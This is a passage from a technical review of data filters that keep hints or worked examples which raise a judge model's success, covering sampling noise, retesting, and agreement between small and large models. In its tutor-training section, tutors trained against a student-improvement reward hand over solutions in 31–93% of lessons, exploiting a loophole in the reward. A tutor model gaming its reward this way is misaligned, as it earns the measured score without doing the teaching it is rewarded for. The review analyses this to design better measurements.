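- **Student's notes only:** the test hides everything the tutor wrote, so the student can use only what it wrote itself.
- **A cost for telling:** the tutor receives a penalty if it hands over the solution or states something false.

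In the sum-of-squares example, the variant might have sum 7 and product 4, which makes the answer 49 − 8 = 41. "The answer is 19" doesn't help here, but "Square the sum" still can if it led the student to write out the expansion in its own words.

The student in the experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It attempted each variant 16 times before the lesson and 16 times after it. When the success rate rises, the reward is based on the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

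gain = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 50% to 70% is therefore a gain of 0.4. The researchers built 8,671 pairs of problems and variants, then trained tutors of several sizes. For a tutor with 4 billion parameters, they removed one condition at a time. The last column of the table shows the share of replies that a model trained to score teaching scored higher than those of human teachers.

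| Training of the tutor | Student's gain on variants | Lessons in which the tutor handed over the solution | Preferred to human teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the cost for telling | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's messages | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Without the variant | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% is unreliable because 40% of the lessons in that version broke off early.

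The most important result for data filters is that the gains in the first column vary little. Even when the tests used a new problem and hid the tutor's messages, a tutor that gave away the solution in 61% of its lessons produced almost the same gain as one that did so in 31%. Two other tutors gave it away in 83% and 93% of lessons and still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. A student can copy a worked method into its own notes and apply it to new numbers, so a good result on the new problem doesn't show who did the reasoning. Only the direct penalty gave tutors an incentive not to give away the solution.

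An uplift filter could take the same precautions by testing each hint on a variant and keeping only the solver's own work in the prompt. This would remove hints that only give the answer, but these results suggest it would not reliably distinguish a hint that leads a solver to a method from one that states the method. The ablation used one model size and one training run per version, so the exact differences between the rows may not replicate.

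The student's parameters also never change, so what Macina and colleagues call learning is an effect of the text left in its prompt, as they acknowledge when they describe the student. Their test measures help in the prompt much better, but it still doesn't measure help from training.

A simpler test can also produce good teaching, at least by some standards. *SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested simulated students on the same problem with the lesson in view. A checker blocked messages that revealed the final answer but allowed intermediate steps and partial solutions. Training with ordinary simulated students raised the tutor's score on an independent benchmark of teaching quality from 52.5% to 73.4%. Training with simulated students who responded only to particular styles of teaching raised it to 79.2%, and human judges preferred that tutor to the untrained one in 79.6% of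 comparisons.

So a reward with an obvious loophole can still improve a tutor if something closes the worst part of the loophole. But these scores describe the tutor's messages and don't measure how much of the students' improvement would remain without the lesson in the prompt. Xu and colleagues did not train the students either.

### Comparing usefulness in the prompt with influence on training

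A few studies directly compare how much an example helps in the prompt with how much it helps in training. *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (Jiao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) scored each training example by the share of target tasks on which adding it to the prompt made the correct output more likely. It then compared this score with an estimate of the effect of training on the example.

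The estimate uses gradients. The gradient of an example's loss (its prediction error) indicates how that error changes with each of the model's parameters, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. A small step of size η on example z changes the loss L on a target z′ by approximately

−η × ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on z reduces the error on z′. The researchers had a theoretical reason to expect the product to agree with the prompt score. In a simplified version of the attention mechanism that language models use, reading an example has the same mathematical form as a training step on it.

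The target tasks were instructions such as "Write a poem about the Autumn". When the training examples were instructions from the same dataset, the rank correlation between the prompt score and the gradient estimate was 0.73 for Pythia-1B and 0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B, where 1 means identical rankings. When the examples were quiz questions, questions about documents or ordinary web text, the correlation fell to between 0.07 and 0.21.

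Jiao and colleagues also trained on each example for one real step and measured the result. The gradient estimate agreed reasonably well with this result for every kind of data, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.88. The prompt score agreed with it only for instructions, and less closely, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.36. The two measures therefore disagree mainly because reading an example has a different effect from training on it, not because of errors in the gradient estimate.

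Among the texts that uplift filters select, a worked solution that a judge uses to solve a similar problem resembles the matched case. A hint may be closer to the mismatched case, because it is advice about a problem while the target is a full solution. These results don't include the correlation for hints, but there is little reason to assume that it would be as high as 0.73.

The researchers then fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 700 randomly chosen examples from each of several score ranges. A judge model compared each tuned model with the untuned one on 805 instructions. Examples that helped on at most half of the target tasks gave a win rate of 56.7%. Those that helped on more than half gave 62.1%, and those above 85% gave 62.3%. But examples that helped on more than 90% of the tasks gave only 51.8%, the lowest win rate. Random variation in 805 comparisons is unlikely to explain a ten-point drop,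 although each figure comes from a single selection of 700 examples. A low threshold thus looks safer than keeping only the highest-scoring examples.

The gradient estimate is itself an imperfect measure. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more elaborate estimates of this type by leaving an example out of one training step, rerunning the rest of training and measuring the difference. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on instructions, an established method had a rank correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the true effect. Their improved method reached 0.28 to 0.67, with the best results at the lowest learning rate. A prompt score that has a correlation of 0.73 with a gradient estimate could therefore have a much weaker correlation with the outcome of a full training run.

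The more practical test for a developer is to select data by how much it helps in the prompt, then train on it. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) did this in *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models*, measuring how much each example helped on a fixed set of varied tasks. A model trained on the top 1% of instruction examples clearly outperformed one trained on the whole dataset.

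In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) refined the method by testing whether each example helps on related but different tasks, giving more weight to help on the less similar ones. This resembles the transfer condition for tutors, and it makes simple leakage less likely, because the answer to one task is seldom the answer to another. They fine-tuned two models on the selected 10% of each of two datasets. In all four cases, the resulting model's wins against a model trained on the full dataset exceeded its losses by 17% to 31% of the test instructions.

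A selection can easily beat the full dataset if the dataset contains a lot of poor material. Han and Huang's method did only slightly better than a simpler filter, which keeps examples whose responses remain hard to predict even with the instruction. It was ahead by one or two percentage points in three cases and behind by about as much in the fourth. Its advantage over random selection was larger. On medical questions, its selection of 30% of the data beat a random 30% on all three tests for both models, by between 2.5 and 19.7 points.

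Both filters succeeded, but they chose mostly different examples. The top tenth by difficulty and the top tenth by help in the prompt shared 10.1% of their examples on one dataset and 14.4% on the other. Two random selections would share about 10%. (The study's abstract describes difficulty and help as negatively correlated, but the study reports positive correlations over the full rankings, at 0.39 and 0.26.) Help in the prompt is therefore one of several useful signs of good training data, and an uplift filter will discard many examples worth training on.

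These experiments used general instructions and measured how predictable a response is, whereas an uplift filter for maths or code measures whether final answers are correct. Testing such a filter as directly would require comparing training on high-uplift hints or worked examples with training on low-uplift ones. HiLL's comparison with and without the transfer weight comes closest, but it varies the reward for a hint writer, not the threshold of a filter.

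### When the trained model writes the hints

The difference between help in the prompt and help from training matters much less for a hint writer such as RLAD's, because its hints are meant for a solver's prompt. The same is true of a model that writes hints to itself, as long as it still does so after training.

Leakage remains a problem even when the model is being trained to write hints, because whoever writes the training hints often knows more than the model will. A writer with a reference solution can put "The answer is 19" in a hint without solving the problem. A model trained on such hints learns to state answers, but in use it has no reference solution and has to find the answer itself. When it can't, it will confidently give the solver a wrong answer.

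The advantage of Qu and colleagues' RLAD solver over a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning shrank on all three benchmarks when the hints were removed. On the competition benchmark AIME 2025, the solver scored 42.5% with hints from the trained hint writer and 38.0% without them. The other model scored 37.9% without hints, so almost all of the solver's advantage disappeared. The advantage fell from 3.2 points to 1.9 on a set of harder problems, and from 1.9 to 0.8 on AMC 2023, an easier competition.

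Training with hints did not make the solver worse, and it may have improved its general skill a little, even though RLAD gave it no reward for solving problems without hints. But a developer who uses the solver without hints would get only part of the improvement measured with hints, and almost none of it on AIME 2025.

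## How chance decides which examples pass

When the filter accepts any increase, 8 or 16 rollouts are usually too few to tell whether an example helped or passed by luck. This contradicts the second premise of the argument for the filter, that a few rollouts are enough.

### The sampling error of an uplift

Suppose a solver's true success rate is p₀ without a hint and p₁ with it, and a developer samples n rollouts in each condition. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured uplift, is

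SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n ]

If both rates are 50% and n is 16, the standard error is 17.7 percentage points. The measured uplift falls within one standard error of the true uplift about two-thirds of the time. A hint that does nothing will appear to change the number of successful rollouts by three or more out of 16, up or down, 38% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

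In the sum-of-squares example, solver A went from 6 correct rollouts to 13 with the hint, an increase of 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. Solver C's fall from 5 to 1 is less certain. If the hint had no effect and C's six successes were spread randomly across the 32 rollouts, at most one would be among the 16 hinted rollouts about 9% of the time.

### What passes when any increase is enough

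Suppose a solver succeeds half the time without a hint, and a filter keeps a hint if the solver succeeds more often in 16 rollouts with it than in 16 without it. If the hint is useless, the two counts tie 14% of the time and the remaining 86% splits evenly, so the hint passes 43% of the time. A hint that raises the success rate to 70% passes about 84% of the time.

Suppose 200 hints in a pool of 1,000 are helpful in this way and the other 800 do nothing. The filter keeps about 168 helpful hints and 344 useless ones. This raises the share of helpful hints from 20% to about a third, but most of the hints it keeps are still false passes.

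A filter of this kind is much better at removing text that misleads the judge than text that makes no difference. Under this rule, a hint that lowers the success rate from 50% to 30% passes only about 9% of the time.

Adding rollouts only slightly raises the helpful share of the kept hints. In this pool, that share is 29% with 4 rollouts per condition, 33% with 16 and 35% with 64. With 64, the filter keeps nearly all the helpful hints, but a useless hint now passes 46% of the time, because ties are rarer and half of the results that aren't ties still show an increase. The rollout count, which RLAD does not report, therefore matters more for how many helpful hints the filter lost than for how many useless ones it kept.

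### Why the kept examples look better than they are

A useless hint passes only if it gets a lucky result, and the filter counts that luck as uplift. In the pool above, the useless hints that pass have an average measured uplift of 16 points. The helpful hints that pass average 25, although their true uplift is 20. Across all the hints that pass, measured uplift averages 19 points, but true uplift averages under 7. Even a hint with four extra successes, which is a measured uplift of 25 points, is more likely to be useless than helpful, because the pool contains many more useless hints.

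Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in systems where a Qwen model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test items. They also scored the instructions on 600 items not used in the choice. When the first round of rewriting produced an accepted change, its apparent gain was too high by an average of 9.1 points with 16 test items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. A statistical model of selection under noise had predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The predictions were close on average but missed by several points in individual settings.

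These experiments involved choosing between instructions rather than training examples, but the same arithmetic applies. A developer who reports the average uplift of the selected hints, measured on the same rollouts used to select them, will overstate the quality of the data.

Developers can use fewer rollouts by running one set of attempts without hints per problem and comparing all of that problem's hints with the result. The errors for those hints are then correlated. If a solver with a true success rate of 50% happens to get 5 of 16 without a hint, each useless hint for that problem needs only 6 to pass, which happens 89% of the time. If the solver happens to get 11, a useless hint needs 12 and passes 4% of the time. Useless hints pass no more often overall than they would with separate baselines, but the passes are concentrated on problems where the baseline was low by chance, so ten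 hints that all seem to help on one problem may have passed only because of its baseline.

When the baseline and each hint get the same number of rollouts, the shared baseline contributes half of the variance in each measured uplift. In Hu and Tang's experiments, which compared several rewrites with one current instruction, the shared part was 40–56%. This shared error cancels when a developer ranks hints for the same problem, but not when the developer keeps every hint that beats the baseline. Extra baseline rollouts are useful because they improve the estimates for many hints at once. Increasing the baseline rollouts from 16 to 64, while leaving each hint at 16, reduces the standard error from 18 points to 14 and the shared part of the variance from a half to a fifth.

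### Retries and problems that only look unsolvable

A baseline of zero is especially easy to beat. Suppose a solver truly succeeds 5% of the time whatever is in its prompt. It will score 0 of 8 about two-thirds of the time, and after that a single success counts as an improvement. The chance that a useless aid passes is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

MagicBeanStalk's effectivity test permits up to four attempts. If the developer replaces each failed aid with another useless one, the chance that one of them passes within four attempts is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

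gpt-oss-120b probably has a success rate below 5% on most of the hard problems. In the fresh-sample control by Lu and colleagues, it solved 118 (9.5%) of the seeds it had earlier failed, and 1.7% of its rollouts were correct. If every seed had that success rate, the model would have solved about 12.5% of them at least once, so the successes must be concentrated in a minority of easier seeds. On seeds like these, a useless aid would pass about 9.5% of the time on the first attempt and at most a third of the time within four attempts.

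That is a much smaller problem than the 81% in the worked example, but it still matters. In the small check of the effectivity test, 6 of the 22 splits passed, and at the control's rate, about two of those passes would be due to luck. Chance may have helped the students in the test more or less often than it helped gpt-oss-120b.

After training on MagicBeanStalk's problems, the model solved 310 of the original seeds at least once. The same control suggests comparing this result with 118 rather than the original score of zero, because the untrained model solved 118 of the seeds when asked again.

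Eight failures are weak evidence of what a model can do. A solver with a true success rate of 31% will score 0 of 8 one time in twenty. Larger samples reduce this uncertainty but don't eliminate it. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) used a set of problems that a model had never solved in an earlier round of sampling, and found that fresh batches of 128 rollouts solved about 19% of them. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) evaluated an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on 60 competition problems, with 128 rollouts per problem each time. The first run left 25 problems unsolved, and the second solved 7 of them, each with exactly one correct rollout.

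*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) compared ways of choosing problems for reinforcement learning. Its trained models solved about 36 problems that the untrained model had never solved, but two training runs with identical settings differed by about 32 such problems, so most of the apparent gain came from chance in sampling.

### Identical prompts, different results

*Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026) shows that a model can get a puzzle right on one run and wrong on another with the same prompt. Its hint experiment tested two models on a set of puzzles with and without hints. Only 40 of the puzzles had hints to remove, so the prompts for the other 215 were the same both times. Between 9 and 13 of those 215 changed from wrong to right, and a similar number changed from right to wrong. Average accuracy on them changed by no more than 1.4 points.

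A filter that made one attempt in each condition would have credited a blank hint with solving 4–6% of these puzzles. For a solver that succeeds half the time on every puzzle, the figure would be 25%. The observed rate is lower because the models solve many puzzles almost every time and others almost never. The average is stable only because errors in each direction cancel. An uplift filter judges each example separately, so this cancellation doesn't make its individual decisions more reliable.

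Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, doesn't solve this. The software that ran both models in *Puzzling-Bench* already used this setting. Xu and colleagues tested whether the way the server groups requests was one cause by running their untrained model twice at zero temperature on 200 maths problems. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 verdicts changed between the runs. With one request at a time, 4 did, so grouping caused most of the variation. Making the answers repeatable would only hide the uncertainty, since a small change of wording could still change an answer.

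### Can noise explain why longer hints sometimes fail?

In *Hint Tuning* (May 2026), success did not rise steadily with hint length on 68–75% of problems. This could mean that correct steps can distract a solver, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of rollouts at each hint length, which the paper does not state. It mentions 8 responses per problem in an initial comparison of models, but its published algorithm makes one call at each length and stops at the first success.

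Suppose every additional step helps, and the solver's success rate rises evenly from 5% to 95% over ten hint lengths. With one attempt at each length, 82% of these sets of ten attempts would include a success with one hint and a failure with a longer one. Noise alone could then produce more reversals than the paper found. Eight attempts at each length would still be too few, because the standard error of the difference in success rate between two neighbouring lengths would be 25 percentage points when success is near 50%.

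Real success rates may jump from near zero to near one, in which case chance would matter much less. Some correct steps probably mislead solvers, but the 68–75% figure isn't a reliable measure of the share of problems where this happens.

Stopping at the first success also gives the solver repeated tries. A solver that succeeds 5% of the time regardless of the hint would succeed within ten hint lengths about 40% of the time, and the algorithm would label the length at which it succeeded as the minimum effective hint.

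### What the remedies give up

The table compares several rules on the same invented pool of 200 helpful and 800 useless hints. "Rollouts" means the number run in each condition, and each hint has its own baseline.

| Rollouts | Rule | Helpful hints kept | Useless hints kept | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any increase | 119 | 291 | 29% |
| 16 | Any increase | 168 | 344 | 33% |
| 16 | At least 4 more successes | 92 | 86 | 52% |
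| 16, then a fresh 16 | Any increase both times | 141 | 148 | 49% |
| 64 | Any increase | 198 | 372 | 35% |
| 64 | At least 7 more successes | 175 | 100 | 64% |
| 64 | At least 13 more successes | 104 | 11 | 91% |

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold, but it also removes helpful hints. At 16 rollouts, requiring four extra successes removes three-quarters of the false passes and nearly half of the helpful hints that had passed. Extra rollouts become useful once the threshold is above zero, because they let the filter distinguish an uplift of 20 points from none.

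How high the threshold should be depends on the pool. Hu and Tang give a formula for candidates whose true effects follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, measured with independent errors of standard error e. To maximise the expected improvement, accept a candidate if its measured gain exceeds

τ = −μ × e² / s²

If the average hint lowers success by 5 points, true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the standard error is 17.7 points, the threshold is about 16 points, or three extra successes out of 16. With 64 rollouts, it drops to 4 points. If the average hint helps, the formula gives a threshold below zero because it assigns no penalty to a useless hint. A developer who wants to avoid training on useless text needs a stricter rule.

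A threshold based on one test run can be too low. All seven false gains that Xu and colleagues found had a single success, so requiring two seemed sufficient. But across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, 5.8% of the problems it had previously missed still counted as solved under the two-success rule. The rate fell to 0.3% only when five successes out of 128 were required.

Retesting the hints that pass keeps more helpful hints than setting a high threshold, at about the same purity. The retest needs a new baseline as well as new hinted rollouts, because reusing the old baseline would carry over its chance error. Retesting also corrects the overstated uplift. In the example, the average uplift among the 512 hints that passed would fall from 19 points in the first batch to about 7 in the second, provided the developer computes it before using the second batch to discard any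 hints. Retesting takes 50% more rollouts and loses the helpful hints that are unlucky the second time.

Splitting the existing rollouts between selection and confirmation is less attractive. Hu and Tang tried this in their self-improvement loops, and the final instructions were 1.6 points worse on average than under "keep if higher", though the difference could easily be due to chance. None of the stricter rules they tested reliably improved whole runs. They suggest that a loop may partly correct itself, because once a lucky rewrite becomes the current instruction, its inflated score makes the next rewrite harder to accept. A data filter lacks this correction because it compares each hint with an unhinted baseline, not with the last accepted hint. Their calibrated thresholds did improve isolated decisions on fresh items, which are closer to what a filter does.

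A developer can also add rollouts gradually and stop when the evidence is strong enough. But a developer who just samples until the hint is ahead will eventually pass any useless hint. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test that stays valid however often the developer checks the results. To apply it to hints, the developer would pair each rollout that has the hint with one that doesn't, and ignore pairs in which both succeed or both fail. A score starts at 1, grows by half whenever only the hinted rollout succeeds, and shrinks by half whenever only the other one does. The hint passes if the score reaches 20. A useless hint has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever passing.

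A hint can pass after as few as eight pairs of rollouts, if all eight are favourable. For a hint that raises success from 50% to 70%, the test needs about 80 pairs on average. For a useless hint, the test normally continues until it reaches the developer's limit.

ZayxShawn tested the method on small models that revise their own prompts. When one real improvement was mixed in with noisy proposals, 30–42% of the changes that the "keep if higher" rule accepted were false improvements, while the betting test accepted only the real one. When the real gain was smaller, at 18 points, the betting test captured 14 of those points.

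Pooling combines evidence from several problems. "Square the sum" should help with any problem that gives a sum and a product, so a developer could try it on ten of them. If the uplift is the same on each, 16 rollouts per condition on each problem reduce the standard error of the average uplift to under 6 points. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) does something similar with instruction documents for coding agents. It runs an agent on ten tasks with and without each document and compares the average gain with the averages produced by randomly flipping the signs of the ten differences. It counts the document as helpful only if random flips rarely produce a gain that large.

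Comparing both conditions on the same problems matters because differences in difficulty then largely cancel. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for comparisons between models. The remaining noise has two sources, which Wang (2025) separates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*: a model answers the same question differently each time, and another set of questions would have given another result. More rollouts reduce only the first, but Wang found that it is usually the larger, so extra rollouts on the same ten problems are worthwhile up to a point. Pooling results across problems can't help with a hint that fits only one problem, and an average over ten can hide that a hint helps with six and harms four.

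False-discovery control limits the expected share of useless examples among those kept by adjusting the threshold to the whole pool. With 16 rollouts, holding that share to about one in ten would require ten extra successes, and only about 2 of the 200 helpful hints would pass. With 64 rollouts, the setting in the last row of the table comes close to the same limit and keeps 104 of them. Xu and colleagues made the approach work by combining eleven evaluations of the untrained model into a baseline of 1,408 rollouts per problem. Their test then produced no false gains in eleven checks. ZayxShawn found that a version designed for a continuing stream of decisions missed the one real improvement at a strict setting.

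A developer who can't do any of this for the whole pool can still gauge the problem by retesting a random 100 of the kept hints. With 16 new rollouts in each condition, the retest would estimate the kept hints' average true uplift to within about 2 points. In the invented pool, this takes a tenth of the rollouts used for filtering and is easily precise enough to distinguish the 19 points measured during filtering from the true uplift of 7.

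## How far weaker and stronger models agree about useful data

With enough rollouts, a filter can accurately measure how much a hint helps the judge model, but the developer wants data that helps the trained model, which may be far larger. The third premise of the argument for the filter is that both models benefit from the same examples. Most of the evidence comes from research on proxy models, small models that developers use to predict what data will be good for a large one.

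### Small proxies for image classifiers

In *Selection via Proxy*, Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019) tested whether a small neural network could choose training data for a large one. They trace the idea to a 1994 system in which a simple statistical classifier picked examples for a decision tree.

One of their datasets was CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. Their large network took about four hours to train on it, and a much shallower one took about half an hour but made more errors. While the small network trained, the researchers counted how often it misclassified each image after previously classifying it correctly. Images that a network learns once and never forgets presumably add little to its training, so they kept the half that the small network forgot most often. The large network was about as accurate after training on this half as after training on everything.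 The whole process, including training the small network, took 2 hours and 20 minutes.

Coleman and colleagues also compared how networks of different depths ranked the images. The rankings from a small and a large network agreed about as well as those from two training runs of the same network. Agreement between reruns is a useful standard because training involves randomness, so even the large network's rankings vary from run to run. For example, a correlation of 0.7 between two models would be low if each model's own reruns correlated at 0.95, but about as high as possible if they correlated at 0.7.

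The method worked less well on other datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs, the researchers could not remove a significant share of the data without increasing the large network's error. On Amazon reviews rated from one to five stars, the selected data was no better than a random sample. Selections by the large networks failed in the same way, so the small proxies did not cause the problem. A weak model's ranking can therefore match a strong model's and still be useless for filtering, if the ranking doesn't measure how useful the data is for training.

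### Using GPT-2 to choose data for LLaMA2

*Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to instruction data for language models. It used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to filter training data for LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, which are more than 50 and 100 times as large.

Their difficulty score uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 10 means that it was about as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens each time. For an instruction x and a response y, the score is

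IFD(x, y) = PPL(y | x) / PPL(y)

where PPL(y | x) is the perplexity of the response when the model sees the instruction and PPL(y) is its perplexity without the instruction. IFD stands for "instruction-following difficulty". If the instruction lowers the perplexity of a response from 12 to 9, the score is 0.75. If it lowers it to 3, the score is 0.25 and the example counts as easy. The filter discards examples with scores of 1 or more, where the instruction doesn't make the response any more predictable, and keeps the highest scores that remain.

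Like uplift, this score compares a model's performance with and without a piece of text in the prompt. Its logarithm has the same form as length-normalised hint reliance, with the sign reversed. But the filter keeps the examples where the text helps least, while an uplift filter keeps those where it helps. *Superfiltering* therefore gives evidence about whether a weak and a strong model agree on such a measurement, but not about whether examples with high uplift make good training data.

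The table compares GPT-2's scores with those of LLaMA2-7B on three datasets.

| Dataset | Rank correlation | Shared examples in the top 5% | Shared examples in the top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.68 | 28% | 49% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.79 | 24% | 51% |
| WizardLM 70k | 0.80 | 42% | 61% |

Two random selections of 5% would share 5% of their examples, so the models agree to some extent. But they agree less about the top examples than the correlations suggest. If the two sets of scores jointly followed a bell curve, the overlap in the top 5% would be about 39% for a rank correlation of 0.68 and about 50% for 0.79. The cut-off at 1 may explain part of the shortfall. The best examples lie just below it, so a tiny difference between the models' scores can put an example at the top of one list and remove it from the other.

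GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B had only about 730 examples in common when each selected its top 5% (2,600) of Alpaca's 52,000 examples. But LLaMA2-7B still did better after training on GPT-2's selection than after training on the whole dataset. When GPT-4 compared the two versions' responses to 218 test instructions, the version trained on the selection had more wins than losses, by 13% of the instructions. A version trained on a random 5% had more losses than wins against the whole-dataset version, by 6%.

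Both results can be true because many examples in Alpaca are interchangeable. Both models gave high scores to requests to write a story and low scores to requests to rewrite a sentence. GPT-2's top 5% included 117 story requests and LLaMA2-7B's included 119, and it matters little which ones each model picked. If each model had drawn its 2,600 examples at random from the same 9,300 good ones, the selections would also have shared 28%, and both would have been equally good for training. Rank correlation mostly reflects broad differences between types of task, while the overlap at the top depends on small differences between similar examples.

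GPT-2's selections were less useful for training than LLaMA2-7B's, though. When LLaMA2-7B scored the data, the resulting model's wins over the full-data model exceeded its losses by 30% of the instructions, compared with 13% when GPT-2 scored it. In direct comparisons, the models trained on GPT-2's selections lost to those trained on LLaMA2-7B's at all three dataset sizes, by 7% to 24% of the instructions. GPT-2's selections improved on random selection by about a third to two-thirds as much as LLaMA2-7B's did. Scoring took 8 minutes with GPT-2 and 161 minutes with LLaMA2-7B.

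The size of the improvement also depended on the dataset. When people compared responses to 100 instructions, they preferred the model trained on the 5% of Alpaca that GPT-2 selected by 50 to 32, with the rest tied. On Alpaca-GPT4, which has better responses, the result was nearly even, at 49 to 46.

Another of the group's experiments shows that agreement between two models does not by itself make a score useful for selecting data. On Alpaca, GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B agreed slightly more about plain perplexity, with a rank correlation of 0.73, than about the difficulty score. But when the group trained a model on the 5% of the data selected by GPT-2's perplexity, it lost more often than it won, and the gap was 74% of the instructions.

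### Ranking whole datasets

Developers also use small models to choose between whole datasets for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general language. They train a small model on a sample of each dataset, then train the large model on the dataset whose small model scored best. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on 23 data recipes, which differed in their mix of sources, quality filters and rules for removing repetitive text. The small models had 70 to 125 million parameters and the large ones up to a billion.

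Developers normally tune a large model's training settings to suit its data, so the researchers tuned the large model separately for each recipe. They then compared how the recipes ranked on the large model and on the small ones. With standard settings for the small models, the rank correlation was below 0.75. When the researchers greatly reduced the small models' learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three. Between a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and the billion-parameter Pythia-1B, it exceeded 0.95. The best learning rates were roughly 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

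The explanation starts from a single training step. A step with learning rate η changes the loss on the test data by approximately

−η × (g_test · g_train) + (η² / 2) × (g_trainᵀ H g_train)

Here g_test and g_train are the gradients of the loss on the test and training data, and H describes the curvature of the test loss. The first term is the gradient estimate that Jiao and colleagues compared with their prompt scores. The second term reflects how far the step overshoots, and it grows with the square of the learning rate.

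Suppose the gradient product is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, and the curvature factor is 10 for A and 2 for B. At a learning rate of 0.01, A reduces the loss more than B (0.0095 versus 0.0079), but at 0.1, B reduces it more than A (0.07 versus 0.05). Wang and colleagues saw such a reversal in practice when a small change in the learning rate switched the ranking of a well-known web dataset and a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text.

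With a tiny learning rate, the first term dominates, and models of different sizes tend to rank datasets similarly by that term. The researchers also proved that these rankings are preserved for a simplified kind of network if it is wide enough. For real language models, the evidence is experimental, and the project required more than 20,000 training runs.

A correlation of 0.95 between two models' rankings of whole datasets is weak evidence that they agree about single examples. Suppose an example's value to each model is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the recipe and is the same for both models, and one specific to that example and model. If the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the specific part has a standard deviation of 1, the two models' values for single examples correlate at only 0.01. When the values are averaged over 10,000 examples per recipe, the specific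 parts mostly cancel and the correlation between recipe averages is 0.99. A small model that is excellent at choosing between recipes could therefore still be almost useless for choosing single examples.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) looked at both levels in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, training models of several sizes on ten datasets and measuring their losses on six test sets. Across the ten datasets, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model were highly correlated with those of a 760-million-parameter model, although training the smaller one took 175 times less compute. For the smallest model, which took 370 times less compute, agreement was poor on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Overall, agreement was closer than Wang and colleagues found at standard learning rates. One likely reason is that the datasets differed more, since six of the ten each came from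 a single source, such as Wikipedia.

On some tests, the small models' losses predicted the large model's losses even though the small models answered no better than chance. This doesn't carry over to an uplift filter, because loss can fall when a model improves slightly, but a solver that fails every problem with and without a hint has zero uplift, even if the hint brought it closer to a solution.

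Khaddaj and colleagues estimated how much each training image contributed to each prediction of an image classifier, then used these estimates to predict the effect of training on random subsets of the data. For the largest ImageNet model, the model's own estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.21 with the actual results, and estimates from models up to 1,000 times smaller reached at least 0.19. The small models' estimates were therefore almost as good as the large model's, though even the large model's estimates predicted the results poorly.

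They then used such estimates to select pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter language model. Selection beat random sampling with every proxy they tried, the smallest of which had 125 million parameters. However, the benefit began to shrink once the proxy took about a quarter as much compute to train as the large model, even though the models still ranked datasets alike when their training compute differed by a factor of 175.

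### When the better data depends on the model's size

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found a case where small and large models need opposite data. They fine-tuned models of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 competition maths problems. One set had long reasoning traces with a lot of checking and reconsidering, and another had short, direct solutions. A separate comparison used solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model and from a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 models, averaged over five maths benchmarks.

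| Trained model | After long traces | After short traces | Advantage of long traces | Advantage of the larger author model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | +6.5 |

Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, but the trend is clear, and four Llama models showed the same switch from short to long traces as size increased. The researchers fine-tuned the largest models with a method that uses less compute, which complicates comparisons with the rest. This difference in method can't explain the switch, because it occurs between 3B and 7B, where the training method was the same.

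A developer who tested both sets on the 1.5B model would choose the short solutions, and the 32B model trained on them would score 59.3 instead of 73.0. This mistake would be far worse than GPT-2's imperfect selection for LLaMA2, which still gave better results than the full dataset.

Whether weaker and stronger models agree probably depends on what makes an example useful. A dull instruction is a poor example for any model, but a long reasoning trace is useful only to a model that can follow it. Models of the same size can also differ. The gap in performance between training on long and short traces was much smaller for a 1.5B model specialised in maths than for the general 1.5B model, which the researchers attribute to the specialised model's greater knowledge of the subject. So a small judge that knows the field well may be a better choice than a larger general one.

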